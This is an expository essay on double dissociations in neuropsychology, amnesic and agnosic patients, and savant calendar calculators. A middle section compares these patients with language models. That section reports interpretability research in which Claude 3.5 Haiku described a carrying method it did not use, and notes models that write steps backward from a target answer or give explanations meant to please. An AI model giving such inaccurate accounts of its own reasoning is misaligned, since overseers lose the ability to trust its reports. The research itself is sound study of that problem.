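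Plunkett pursued the idea on a larger scale with Stephan Bandelow in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology* (2006). They trained one network to form the plurals of 2,280 English nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs, of which 122 were irregular. It learned almost all of them. They then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a different random 1% of the connections. By their strictest definition, a copy showed a dissociation if it kept at least 95% of its original performance on one kind of verb and no more than 50% on the other. In 126 copies, performance held up on regular verbs but not on irregular verbs, and in one copy the reverse happened.

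A single reverse case is enough for a double dissociation, but such cases are very rare. The probability that two damaged copies picked at random would form a contrasting pair is 2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. The risk of finding such a pair is higher in practice, because researchers tend to publish the most striking patients rather than random ones.

Some chance dissociations appear only because the networks are small. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 units in its middle layer on the 256 possible strings of eight binary digits. The network had to copy 224 of the strings exactly and reverse the last three digits of the other 32, the exceptions. Removing one particular unit caused errors on 0.9% of the ordinary strings and 50% of the exceptions. Removing another caused errors on 50%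 of the ordinary strings and 25% of the exceptions. Neither unit had an identifiable function, but in such a small network a single unit can have a large effect on the output.

A brain has far more neurons than these networks have units, and losing one neuron makes little difference. When Bullinaria and Chater used larger networks, in which each unit contributed only a little, damage always impaired exceptions more than ordinary items, so only a single dissociation remained. Getting rid of the misleading cases, in which ordinary items suffered more, took tens or even hundreds of times as many middle units as the task required. Plunkett and Bandelow's network had about 58,000 connections, compared with roughly 250 in the 16-unit network, so the objection about size is weaker against their result, though their single reverse case is limited evidence.

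Bullinaria himself later obtained a strong double dissociation even in a large network without modules. It was between irregular items that appeared often in training and regular items that appeared rarely. Networks learn both frequent items and regular items more securely, so frequency protected one group and regularity protected the other, and which group was more impaired depended partly on the kind of damage. In English, irregular verbs tend to be common, so researchers who compare patients' regular and irregular verbs could easily mistake an effect of frequency for an effect of grammar.

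### The critics' general case

Nick Chater argued in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) that the problem extends well beyond neural networks. He imagines someone who knows no anatomy trying to work out how digestion works from what people can eat. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. A single system digests both foods, and only some small chemical details differ, but the investigator might conclude that the body has a separate system for each. Likewise, two mental tasks could share nearly all their machinery and still dissociate completely if each had one tiny component of its own.

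Chater also describes cases in which neither task has any component of its own. Blisters from javelin practice may stop someone from throwing the javelin but not from putting the shot, while blisters from shot-put practice may do the reverse, because they form in slightly different places on the hand. Yet both sports use the whole arm and hand. In other cases, people can compensate for an injury in one task but not in the other. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write legibly on a blackboard. Someone with injured legs can write on the board from a chair but can't reach the fruit. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks, so the double dissociation comes entirely from how injured people compensate.

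Shallice had already described a double dissociation that doesn't involve distinct components. If two patients have blind spots in different parts of the visual field, one may see at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other at 15 but not at 9. The cells responsible for the two positions belong to one continuous map, and few people would call them separate systems.

In *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001), Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone objected instead that researchers who look for double dissociations assume from the start that the mind consists of modules. When a patient doesn't fit, the researchers can say the case was not pure enough and look for a purer one, or they can divide a module into two. Neither response tests the assumption. Van Orden and his colleagues used reading disorders as their example because researchers had never agreed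 on which patients counted as pure cases.

The critics are right that a double dissociation doesn't logically entail separate modules, but it is less clear that many neuropsychologists ever thought it did. Teuber once called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof", but by 1968 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz was writing about its "logical insufficiency", and in 1988 Shallice himself complained that people were treating it almost as a logical inference.

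### Davies's reply

Davies argues that the critics have refuted a rule that the field never needed. No evidence in any science entails the theory that explains it. Scientists choose the best available explanation, and a double dissociation can make one explanation better than another without proving it. He remarks that researchers have written influential papers on what double dissociations prove or what we can infer from them, but nobody publishes a paper on what data in general prove.

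On this view, the simulations matter because they add serious alternative explanations for double dissociations. When neuropsychologists explained reading with diagrams of boxes and arrows, a double dissociation had an obvious explanation if each task had its own box but none if the tasks shared every box, so researchers could choose separate boxes without much thought. Networks such as Plaut's showed in detail how shared machinery could produce the same result, so the choice now depends on other evidence too.

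Davies uses Bayes' theorem to explain how a double dissociation can shift the odds in favour of a two-route theory. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the double dissociation if there are two routes, and divided by its probability if there is only one. Plunkett and Bandelow's simulation gives an estimate of 1.3 in a million for the single-route probability. To estimate the two-route probability, Davies suggests building a network with one route for regular verbs and another for irregular verbs, and damaging it at random in the same way.

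Suppose contrasting pairs turned out to be ten times as common in the two-route network as in the single-route network. A double dissociation would then multiply the odds in favor of the two-route theory by ten. A researcher who had thought the odds were 20 to 1 against two routes should now think they are 2 to 1 against, which still favors the single-route theory.

How often each deficit occurs and where the damage lies can also add to the evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow's network lost only irregular verbs more than a hundred times as often as it lost only regular verbs. A theory with two separate routes gives no reason to expect such a lopsided result, so it would help to know how often patients have each deficit. Teuber's original definition also required the two patients to have injuries in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition because they wanted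 to study the mind rather than the brain. Despite their doubts, Plunkett and Bandelow agree that the case for separate mechanisms is stronger when the injuries don't overlap.

Chater holds a similar view. He thinks each case should be judged on its merits, and that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence against a whole class of theories if they cannot reproduce it. His example is phonological dyslexia, difficulty reading invented words. Some single-route networks of the time had trouble reproducing it, which was a reason to doubt those networks whether or not anyone had found a patient with the reverse deficit.

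### Separable performance and separate modules

A double dissociation shows that damage can impair performance on one task while sparing another, and that other damage can do the opposite. None of the simulations casts doubt on this. Plaut's network lost most of its ability to read abstract words while keeping much of its ability to read concrete ones. Separate modules for each ability are one possible explanation, and the simulations provide others. If Shallice's assumptions hold, a double dissociation that passes his test rules out the strongest one-mechanism claim, that every task draws on a single resource. A weaker version, in which one network learns many tasks and uses different parts of itself to different degrees, could still be true.

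The lack of a double dissociation is not good evidence for a single mechanism either, since a stroke, for example, can damage neighbouring modules together. Modules that are not neighbours can also be hard to tell apart. Bullinaria and Chater describe a hypothetical network of 400 units, in which 100 units do long multiplication, another 100 do long division and both modules share the other 200. A large random lesion would almost certainly hit both modules, so a researcher could damage the network thousands of times without discovering that they were separate.

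A double dissociation also cannot show how often people without brain damage are good at one ability and poor at another. For example, healthy people with a strong left hand usually have a strong right hand, because the same genes, nutrition and exercise affect both. But a broken wrist weakens only the hand on that side. A doctor who saw one patient with a broken left wrist and another with a broken right wrist would have a perfect double dissociation, and could still predict a healthy person's grip strength in one hand fairly well from their grip strength in the other.

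## Patients who can do what they cannot report

K.F. and C.K. each lost one skill and kept another. Other patients can do a task well but cannot say correctly what they have learned, seen or done. These cases matter because people often judge skill by explanations. A driving examiner asks about stopping distances, and most of us feel safer with a surgeon who can describe the operation clearly.

### H.M. and the mirror

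In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man, known as H.M., to treat his severe epilepsy. The seizures became much rarer, but H.M. now forgot events almost as fast as they happened. His intellect did not suffer. In 1962 his IQ was 118, but he scored only 64 on a memory scale (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968, *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome*).

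That same year Brenda Milner, a psychologist in Montreal, published an experiment in which H.M. traced a five-pointed star. The star had a double border, and he had to keep his pencil between the two lines while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. The task is hard at first because people's usual corrections send the pencil the wrong way. *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* explains that researchers score it by the time taken and by how often the pencil crosses a border. H.M. did ten trials on each of three days. His errors fell, and he kept the skill from one day to the next. Yet Squire (2009) reports in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* that, at the end, H.M. did not remember having done the task before.

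Few people have practised drawing in a mirror, so H.M. was probably not relying on an old skill. He also could not have kept the task in mind from one day to the next, because he lost new information as soon as something distracted him. But Milner gave no scores for healthy people, so her experiment could not show whether he learned at a normal rate. In later studies that included healthy people, H.M. began worse than they did but still improved steadily. John Gabrieli and colleagues gave him seven trials a session on three successive days, then tested him again after a week, after 15 days and after nearly a year, when he still had the skill.

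Practice didn't help H.M. with everything. In one maze he had to learn a route with 28 choice points. Healthy people of similar age and intelligence learned it in fewer than 25 trials, but he made no progress in 215. Milner and colleagues then covered most of the board, leaving a route short enough for him to hold in mind. He needed 155 trials to complete it three times in a row without a mistake, but he still benefited from the practice when they retested him over the next two weeks. He could evidently learn a sequence of turns, but extremely slowly.

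H.M. also took a card-sorting test in which he had to work out from the examiner's responses whether to sort by colour, shape or number. The rule changed without warning whenever he got ten cards right in a row. He completed all six stages in 84 cards, with unusually few errors from sticking to an old rule. Afterwards he assumed he had used the same rule throughout. Milner and colleagues suspected that his amnesia had helped him, since he quickly forgot a rule once it stopped working. In mirror drawing he only forgot that he had practised, whereas here he was wrong about how he had just done the task.

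### Reading words in a mirror

Milner's experiment left two questions open. H.M. traced a star each time, so he might have learned the movements for that shape rather than mirror drawing in general. Learning movements might also have been the only kind of learning he could still do.

Neal Cohen and Larry Squire dealt with both questions in a 1980 experiment, which *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes. Eight people with amnesia and six without it read aloud sets of three nouns in mirror writing. Four of the eight had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking. Three had amnesia from electroconvulsive therapy and one from a brain injury. The participants read five blocks of ten sets a day for three days, and one more block 13 weeks later. Half the sets recurred throughout the experiment, and the rest were new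 each time.

Readers can get faster at repeated words by remembering them, but they can get faster at new words only by getting better at reading mirror writing. The amnesic patients improved on new words as quickly as the healthy readers did, but gained less from repetition, as expected of people who did not remember the words. Because their amnesia had varied causes, the result was less likely to depend on one person's unusual injury.

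Cohen and Squire concluded that the brain has separate systems for declarative and procedural memory. Declarative memory is the conscious memory of facts and events, while procedural memory supports skills that people learn gradually and find hard to report. Squire and others later divided procedural memory into habits, simple conditioning and several other forms of learning.

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Stanley and Krakauer (2013) dispute that H.M. had acquired a skill, because someone told him what to do every time he traced the star. They also cite a 2010 study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, in which amnesic patients got better at using unfamiliar tools from day to day, but only because the researchers explained the tools again each day. We wouldn't call a tennis player skilled if she had to be told what a racket was before every match. In Stanley and Krakauer's view,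 the patients had improved only in "motor acuity", the precision and smoothness of a movement, while a skill also requires knowing which movement to make.

This is a fair objection to the popular idea that H.M. had the skill without any of the knowledge. He knew what he was supposed to do while he was doing it, and he might have been able to describe it. But Stanley and Krakauer don't think such knowledge has to be verbal. They imagine a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but can explain how he does it only by swinging his fists and saying "this is how". So even on their account, someone who judged the boxer by what he could put into words would underestimate him.

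### D.F. and the slot

D.F. was 34 when a badly vented water heater filled her shower with carbon monoxide in 1988. She survived with visual form agnosia, an inability to identify things by their shape. She could still see colours and textures fairly well but could not tell a square block from an oblong one.

In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues tested her with a slot that they could set at different angles. She could not hold a card at the slot's angle when asked to do so without reaching towards it, but she posted the card through the slot accurately. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes a similar experiment in which video showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it left its starting position. She saw the same kind of slot and held the same card in both tasks, so neither poor eyesight nor a clumsy wrist could easily explain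 the difference.

D.F. showed the same contrast with rectangular blocks that differed in width but had equal surface areas. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) review these experiments in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*. When she reached for a block, she opened her finger and thumb wider for wider blocks before touching them. But when she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the gap between them was unrelated to the block's width. She understood the task, since with her eyes closed she could show a width of 5 centimetres as accurately as healthy people could.

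When the researchers took the block away and waited two seconds before asking her to show how she would pick it up, her grip no longer matched its width. Healthy people could still match it after 30 seconds. Poor memory does not explain the difference, because she opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry, both of which she had handled before the accident. Apparently she could not remember the block's shape because she had never consciously perceived it.

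People with optic ataxia have the opposite problem. They can describe what they see but have severe trouble reaching for it accurately, as *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* explains. In 1992 Goodale and Milner proposed that the brain has two visual pathways. The ventral stream runs from the early visual areas down towards the temporal lobe and produces what we consciously see. The dorsal stream runs up to the parietal lobe and guides movements. D.F. had damage on both sides of the brain in a ventral area that helps people recognise objects, whereas optic ataxia usually follows damage to the dorsal stream. Brain scans showed that a dorsal area important for grasping was still active when D.F. picked things up.

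The double dissociation holds only for some kinds of action, because D.F. and the optic ataxia patients share a deficit. People with optic ataxia most often misreach for things at the edge of their vision, and so does D.F., although she can point accurately at things straight ahead. She also has some dorsal damage, which has increased over the years. Whitwell and colleagues attribute her misreaching to this damage, an explanation that fits their theory.

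### Is D.F.'s grasp really normal?

In 2012, Marc Himmelbach and colleagues re-examined the early results by comparing D.F.'s scores on three tasks with those of 20 new control participants of her age. They used statistical tests like those Crawford and Garthwaite developed for single patients. Her grip on the rectangular blocks was within the normal range. But she was slightly worse than the controls at posting the card, and when she picked up smooth pebble-like shapes, she placed her fingers in less stable positions.

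D.F. therefore had what neuropsychologists call a strong dissociation, in which a patient is impaired on both tasks but much more on one than on the other. In a classic dissociation, one of the two abilities is normal. Whitwell and colleagues accepted that D.F.'s dissociation was strong rather than classic. When they pooled several studies of her grasping, they found that she adjusted her grip to the width of the blocks less than healthy people did. Her estimates of width were still no better than chance, and the gap between her two abilities was far outside the range of the controls.

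Thomas Schenk raised a more serious challenge, also in 2012. He suspected that D.F. was relying on touch. Each time she picked up a block, she felt how wide it was, and she might have used this to correct for her poor vision on later attempts. She got no such help when she only estimated a width. Schenk tested this by using a mirror to make D.F. see a block where there was none. When she reached for it, her fingers touched nothing, and her grip no longer varied with the width of the block she saw.

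Whitwell and colleagues instead thought that someone who reaches for an object that isn't there is only pretending to grasp it, and that pretending depends on consciously seeing the object's shape. Healthy people's grips also changed when there was nothing to touch, and looked more like their deliberate estimates of width.

They then repeated Schenk's experiment with a real block behind the mirror. Its width stayed the same while the width of the block D.F. saw varied, so she felt a block at the end of every reach but could not tell from touch whether her grip had been right. On Schenk's account, she should have failed again, but she adjusted her grip to the block she saw. In another experiment, they let her pick up each block just after she had estimated its width, so that she had as much help from touch as in grasping. Her estimates did not improve.

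These results count strongly against Schenk's explanation. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* adds that D.F.'s grip also varied normally with an object's width when she looked at the object but reached to a spot beside it, where her fingers met the table. However, the two-pathway theory must then also assume that the dorsal stream controls a grasp properly only if the hand touches something at the end. Goodale and David Milner, who proposed the theory, also wrote the 2014 reply, with one co-author, so independent tests would be welcome.

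Like D.F., a patient called J.S. could grasp objects whose shapes he could not identify, though his ventral damage was in a somewhat different place. Whitwell, Goodale and a colleague studied a young woman with damage to the main visual area on one side of her brain. Her grip matched the width of objects she could not consciously see at all.

### Explanation as a test of skill

Someone with optic ataxia may correctly say that a slot is vertical but miss it when trying to put a card through. The patient D.F. cannot tell the slot's angle but puts the card through accurately. Since people can describe something correctly without being able to act on it skillfully, and vice versa, neither ability is a sure test of the other.

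A test of one ability can still be good evidence of another. Almost everyone who can see the angle of a letterbox can also post a letter through it. A physics student who correctly explains why a bicycle stays up may be unable to ride one, but an examiner testing her understanding of the physics should still ask for the explanation. The patients' cases are a warning about less familiar situations, where an examiner doesn't know how the two abilities are connected.

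Examiners of large language models are in that situation. The models explain things fluently, and people can easily take a good explanation as a sign that a model will do the task well, or a good answer as a sign that the model's account of how it reached that answer is true.

### How a Claude model adds

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. The paper traced which internal features influenced which others as the model worked on tasks such as adding 36 and 59.

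The model added 36 and 59 using two sets of steps. One combined rough values, such as "about 36" and "about 60", to reach a total of around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer had to end in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method that children learn at school, which it had not used: adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

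That explanation is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't describe what the model did. The model probably learned to explain arithmetic from text in which people describe carrying the 1. It had to learn to produce correct sums in whatever way worked, and nothing required its method to match its explanation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of the same research, mentions another mathematical example in which the model started from the answer it was supposed to reach and then wrote steps that led to it.

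### Potemkin understanding

Claude could add but misdescribed how it did so. Models can also do the reverse, describing a concept correctly and then misapplying it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The models they tested often could not produce an example of a concept they had just defined. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

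People misapply concepts too. Many students can define a sonnet but would struggle to write one, because writing one is much harder. The ABAB example is stranger because anyone who can explain the scheme and recognise a failed rhyme can usually find a word that fits. A single failure might still come from the way a model receives text, which gives it no direct access to how words sound. That explanation works less well for concepts unrelated to sound, such as those in game theory and psychological biases, which Mancoridis and colleagues also tested.

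Among these patients, people with optic ataxia are the closest parallel to the language model, since they can describe a slot correctly and then act on it wrongly. But they describe the slot in speech and act on it with an arm, while the model produced text in both tasks. Writing the definition was as much a performance as writing the poem, and the model may have defined the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly simply because correct definitions of it are common in the text it learned from.

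### Can models report their own processing?

The 2025 study examined only a few cases in one model. Research from 2026 gives a more favourable picture of what models can report about themselves, though much depends on what counts as an accurate report.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model turns down a loan application and explains that the applicant's income was too low. The explanation should help a reader guess the model's decisions about similar applicants if income was the real reason, but not much if the real reason was the applicant's age. Across 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, self-explanations did improve predictions. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models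 were stronger. This suggests that the models had some information about themselves that an outsider could not work out from the answer alone.

But Claude's account of its addition would do very well on such a test. Someone who believed that the model carried the 1 would correctly predict its answer to almost any easy sum, because carrying gives the same answer as the method the model actually uses. An explanation can therefore let people predict very accurately what a model will do and still be wrong about how the model does it.

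*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) separates these two questions. It calls a self-report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if the model gives the report because it is true. A model could give a faithful report by luck, or because it had learned the right words separately. The researchers trained a model to make choices according to particular preferences, then asked it about those preferences in a new conversation, where it could not see its earlier choices. The model learned to make the choices well before it could describe its preferences. Although the researchers never trained it to describe itself, its faithfulness later rose sharply to 0.83, when its performance on the choices was 0.92.

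The researchers then estimated which internal parts of the model influenced its choices and which influenced its reports. Several experiments suggested that a small shared part contributed to both. This is better evidence of grounding than a correct report alone. However, the evidence concerns preferences that the researchers had trained into the model, and a model that can report a preference may still be unable to report how it does addition.

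*Introspective Coupling* (2026) also found a link between behaviour and report. The researchers trained a model to explain itself, using a fixed set of target explanations. These became outdated as the model's behaviour drifted during training. The model's own explanations matched its new behaviour better than the target explanations did, although nobody had trained it to report the change.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical.

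One paper argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs, that asking for an explanation can change the decision itself, and that a model may give whatever explanation seems likely to please. The evidence of a shared cause makes the first claim look too strong, but the other two still apply. The paper also points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Researchers who test an explanation against a second run may therefore be comparing it with a different process from the one it was meant to explain.

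Researchers have no agreed way to settle these disputes. They cannot observe a model's reasons directly, so each test uses a stand-in for them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary with the task and the model. For now, a model's self-explanation is a useful clue to its future behaviour but weak evidence about the steps that led to an answer.

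### Where the parallel with patients breaks down

H.M. made a mistake similar to Claude's at least once. His father had packed his suitcase for a trip to Boston while his mother was in hospital. When the researchers asked the next day who had packed it, H.M. said that it must have been his mother, because "she always does these things". He had no memory of it, so he answered from what usually happened. Claude may likewise have said that it carried the 1 because that is what people usually do when they add.

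Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, H.M. and D.F. lost something they once had. Before his operation, H.M. could have remembered who packed a suitcase, and D.F. could once see the angle of a slot. Their brains had connected action with conscious memory or perception until an injury separated them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no injury, and there is no reason to think it ever had an accurate account of how it adds. The mismatch between its addition and its account came from ordinary training. The 2026 experiments suggest that training can also create a missing connection, which no one has managed to do for D.F.

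The patients also usually knew that something was wrong. H.M. apologised for forgetting people's names and compared his state to waking from a dream. On the journey to Boston he had said he was not sure who had packed the bag. Claude gave no such warning when it explained its sum, so a reader who saw only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

Researchers can also examine the inside of a model far more directly than they can D.F.'s brain. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network to add whole numbers and checked its entire method, including how it handled rare cases, so they did not need to ask it how it added. Nobody can yet check a large general-purpose model so completely, which is why people are still tempted to treat its own explanations as evidence.

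## Savants: exceptional skill alongside disability

People with savant syndrome have an exceptional skill alongside a disability that usually dates from early childhood, whereas H.M. and D.F. each kept an ordinary ability after an injury. The skill is typically in art, music, calendar calculation, arithmetic, or mechanical and spatial work, and they often have an excellent memory too. At least half of them are autistic. Autism is a developmental condition that involves difficulty with social communication, narrow interests and unusual sensitivity to sights, sounds or touch.

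Some savants have a skill that is exceptional only compared with their other abilities, such as a child who speaks very little but memorises car number plates. "Prodigious" savants are so skilled, Treffert (2014) writes, that anyone else with their ability would be called a prodigy or genius. The autistic artist Stephen Wiltshire, for example, draws minutely detailed cityscapes from memory. A few people acquire savant skills only after a brain injury or illness.

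### How common the skills are

Estimates of how many autistic people have a savant skill range from about 10% to 63%. The lowest comes from Bernard Rimland's 1978 postal survey of parents, and the highest from Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (*Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, 2014). Sven Bölte and Fritz Poustka (2004), Howlin, Goode and colleagues (*Savant skills in autism*, 2009), and Bennett and Heaton (2012) found intermediate rates.

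| Survey | Autistic people assessed | Who judged | What counted as a skill | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland | About 5,400 children | Parents, by post | Any "special abilities" | 9.8% |
| Bölte and Poustka | 254, mean age 16, mean IQ 73 | Parents, in an interview | Currently above the person's own level and above others of that age | 13% |
| Howlin and colleagues, questionnaire | 93, mean age 34 | Parents | Above the person's own level and above others of that age | 25.8% |
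| Howlin and colleagues, tests | 87, mean age 24 | Testers | One part of an IQ test at least 1 standard deviation above the population mean and 2 above the person's own mean | 26.4% |
| Bennett and Heaton | 125, mean age 10 | Parents, by questionnaire | Outstanding for the person's level of functioning | 42% |
| Meilleur and colleagues | 254, mean age 11, mean IQ 87 | Parents, in an interview | Above the person's own level and above others of that age, now or in the past | 62.6% |

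Howlin and colleagues' two rates are almost the same but mostly describe different people. Parents reported a skill in 24 people and the tests identified 23, but only eight of the 39 people who qualified met both standards. IQ tests contain no music, drawing or calendar questions, so they miss many of the skills that parents notice. The test standard is also fairly low, since about one person in six scores at least a standard deviation above the mean on any one test. None of these surveys shows how many autistic people are prodigious savants, who must be much rarer.

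Bölte and Poustka used the same kind of interview as Meilleur and colleagues, with the same number of people, but found a rate about a fifth as high. Meilleur and colleagues point out that they also counted skills people had since lost, but this can explain little of the gap, because only about 5% of people had lost all their skills. Participants in the Meilleur study also had higher IQs, and those with a skill tended to be older and to score higher on intelligence tests. Parents reported a skill in 28% of children aged two to five but in 78% of those aged 14 or over. Parents and interviewers may also have differed on how good a skill must be to count. According to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* (2020), relying on parents' reports may put children without exceptional talent in the savant group.

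### Finding the weekday of a date

Calendar calculators are savants who can say what day of the week a date fell on, often within a few seconds. Mathematical formulas give the answer, but most calendar savants are too poor at arithmetic to be using them. Yearly calendars also repeat, because a year can begin on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year, which gives only 14 possible calendars.

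Someone who knew that 1 March 2015 was a Sunday could work out the weekday of 18 September 1987 as follows:

1. An ordinary year moves each date on by one weekday and a leap year moves it on by two. The 28 years from 1987 to 2015 include seven leap days, so dates move by 28 + 7 = 35 days, which is exactly five weeks. The two years therefore have the same calendar.
2. 1 June comes 92 days after 1 March, or 13 weeks and one day, so it was a Monday. 1 September comes another 92 days later, so it was a Tuesday.
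3. The 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month share a weekday, so 15 September was also a Tuesday.
4. 18 September comes three days later, so it was a Friday.

The 28-year rule fails across 1900 and 2100 because they are not leap years, but the whole calendar repeats every 400 years. Some months also start on the same weekday, such as March and November, which begin exactly 35 weeks apart.

A savant might use rules like these, remember the weekday of each date separately, or memorise a few "anchor" dates and count from them. Asking savants which method they use rarely helps. *Calendar calculating savants with autism* (Jarrett, 2009) describes three who could not say how they found their answers. Another savant, FC, said he thought of the weekdays as musical notes, from C for Monday to B for Sunday. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* (2014) reports that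 he correctly answered nine of ten questions about past dates and nine of ten about future ones. The notes may help him keep track of the weekdays, but they do not explain how he knows which note a date should have.

### Memorised dates or learned rules?

Researchers study the speed of savants' answers and the mistakes they make for clues to their methods. Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, describe a priming effect. Calendar savants name the weekday of 1 November faster if the previous question was about 1 March, which falls on the same weekday, than if it was about 1 September. This suggests that they know which months start on the same day of the week.

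In 1986, Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor tested savants' knowledge of such rules, using dates chosen for the purpose. Savants may notice the pattern in chosen dates and use it to answer, even if they don't use that method elsewhere. Kennedy and Squire (2007), in *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, instead asked two people about more than 1,500 dates each. DG, a boy aged nine and ten during the main tests, got 82% right for 1993 to 1998. RN, a man in his thirties, got 78% right for 1971 to 1999. Both did much worse on years well outside their lifetimes, so they probably did not know the 28-year rule.

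DG was especially accurate on the first day of the month, with 96% correct. If he had been counting from that day, he should have been slower and less accurate on later dates in the month, but Kennedy and Squire found no such trend. They also tested him while he was still learning the 1993 calendar. When he knew the weekday of the first or last day of a month, he got only 22% of the other dates in that month right, no better than when he didn't know it, so apparently he had simply learned those days first.

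In another test, Kennedy and Squire told DG the weekdays of two dates in an unnamed year and asked him for the weekdays of other dates in that year. He got 78 out of 79 right. RN got 11 out of 60, about what guessing would produce. Kennedy and Squire suggest that both men had memorised the 14 possible calendars. That fits DG's result, since he could evidently tell from two dates which calendar he needed, but RN may have learned his years one by one.

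A savant called Donny could name the weekday for dates in any year from 1 to 9999, often in less than a second, which memory alone cannot explain. In *Memory, Rule, And Arithmetic In Calendar Calculation*, Thioux, Klaiman and Schultz (2008) repeat a proposal that Marc Thioux and colleagues developed for Donny in 2006. They propose that a calendar savant memorises a large number of dates and works out the rest with some calendar rules and simple arithmetic.

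The mistakes also differ from one savant to another. An 18-year-old called L.E. was usually wrong by a single day, and he became slower and less accurate as dates got further from the present. Iavarone, Patruno and colleagues (2007), in *Brief Report*, took this as a sign that he was computing his answers, even though he could explain little about the calendar's structure. A man called DBC made mistakes on dates scattered randomly through the year, and a year later he made different ones. He could also work in reverse, finding the dates that fell on a given weekday. Mottron, Lemmens and Gagnon (2006), in *Non-Algorithmic Access to Calendar Information in a Calendar Calculator with Autism*, concluded that he did not follow a fixed procedure.

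The psychologist Richard Cowan followed two boys, aged five and six, who were still learning calendar calculation. They knew the calendars for fewer than ten years and needed more than ten seconds to answer. Cowan told Tes, a magazine for teachers, that both boys studied calendars deliberately but also noticed regularities and used them to answer questions. If other savants begin this way, they may discover the rules by memorising dates.

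### What general ability still explains

The evidence is mixed on whether savants have exceptional memories in general or only for their subject. Heavey (1997) compared ten calendar calculators, most of them autistic, with matched controls and found that the savants had better memories only for calendar-related material. DG showed much the same pattern, learning lists of dates better than three controls but sentences and numbers worse. RN, however, did better than his three controls on all of these. Bennett and Heaton (2017), in *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants*, also found a broader advantage. Autistic children with savant skills had exceptional working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, and did better than other autistic children on tests of analytic skill.

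Studies disagree about whether savant skills are related to IQ. In 1984, O'Connor and Hermelin found no relation between intelligence and skill among calendar calculators, and Bölte and Poustka found that savants were no more intelligent than other autistic people. But Meilleur and colleagues found an average IQ of about 90 among people with a parent-reported skill and 80 among those without one.

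Their definition may have helped to produce that difference. To qualify, a person had to be better at something than others of the same age, which is easier for someone with a higher IQ. Meilleur and colleagues also looked for "perceptual peaks", scores on a pitch test or a pattern-copying test at least one standard deviation above the person's own IQ. They found peaks in 57.5% of autistic participants and 13.2% of the others. People with lower IQs were more likely to have a peak, as one would expect when scores are compared with the person's own IQ. Researchers can therefore find that exceptional skill goes with high or low intelligence, depending on whether they compare a person's performance with other people's or with that person's own IQ.

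Whether a talent looks isolated also depends on which IQ test is used. On the Wechsler scales, which include many verbal questions, the autistic people in the main sample averaged 0.85 standard deviations below the population mean. On Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles, they averaged 0.54 above it, although not everyone took both tests. The autistic participants' scores for pitch and pattern-copying were high compared with their Wechsler IQs but not with their Raven scores. Someone who seems to have an isolated talent may therefore have good general reasoning that doesn't show on a verbal test.

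Leon Miller came to a similar view when he reviewed research on savants for *Psychological Bulletin* in 1999. He concluded that their skills have much in common with the same skills in people without disabilities, and that savants usually reach at least an average score on some part of an IQ test.

### Practice and attention to detail

Savants spend a lot of time on their subjects, and researchers disagree about why. Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital suggested that autistic people who take less interest in others have more time and attention for a hobby. Julia Simner and colleagues suggested that savants have an obsessive urge to rehearse. Other researchers emphasise perception. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues proposed that sharp senses make people attend closely to detail, which helps them notice rules. Laurent Mottron and colleagues proposed that autistic people are unusually good at detecting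 regularities, such as those that link dates to weekdays.

Hughes and colleagues gave questionnaires to 44 autistic people with a savant skill, 36 without one and 31 people who were neither autistic nor savants. The autistic savants reported more sensory sensitivity, more interest in systems, more technical and spatial ability, and a stronger need to get things "just right" than the other autistic people did. They did not report poorer social skills, which counts against Happé and Vital's theory. The two autistic groups did not differ reliably in attention to detail, but the data were too weak to rule a difference out. The researchers compared these two groups on 17 scales, so one of the four differences could easily be due to chance.

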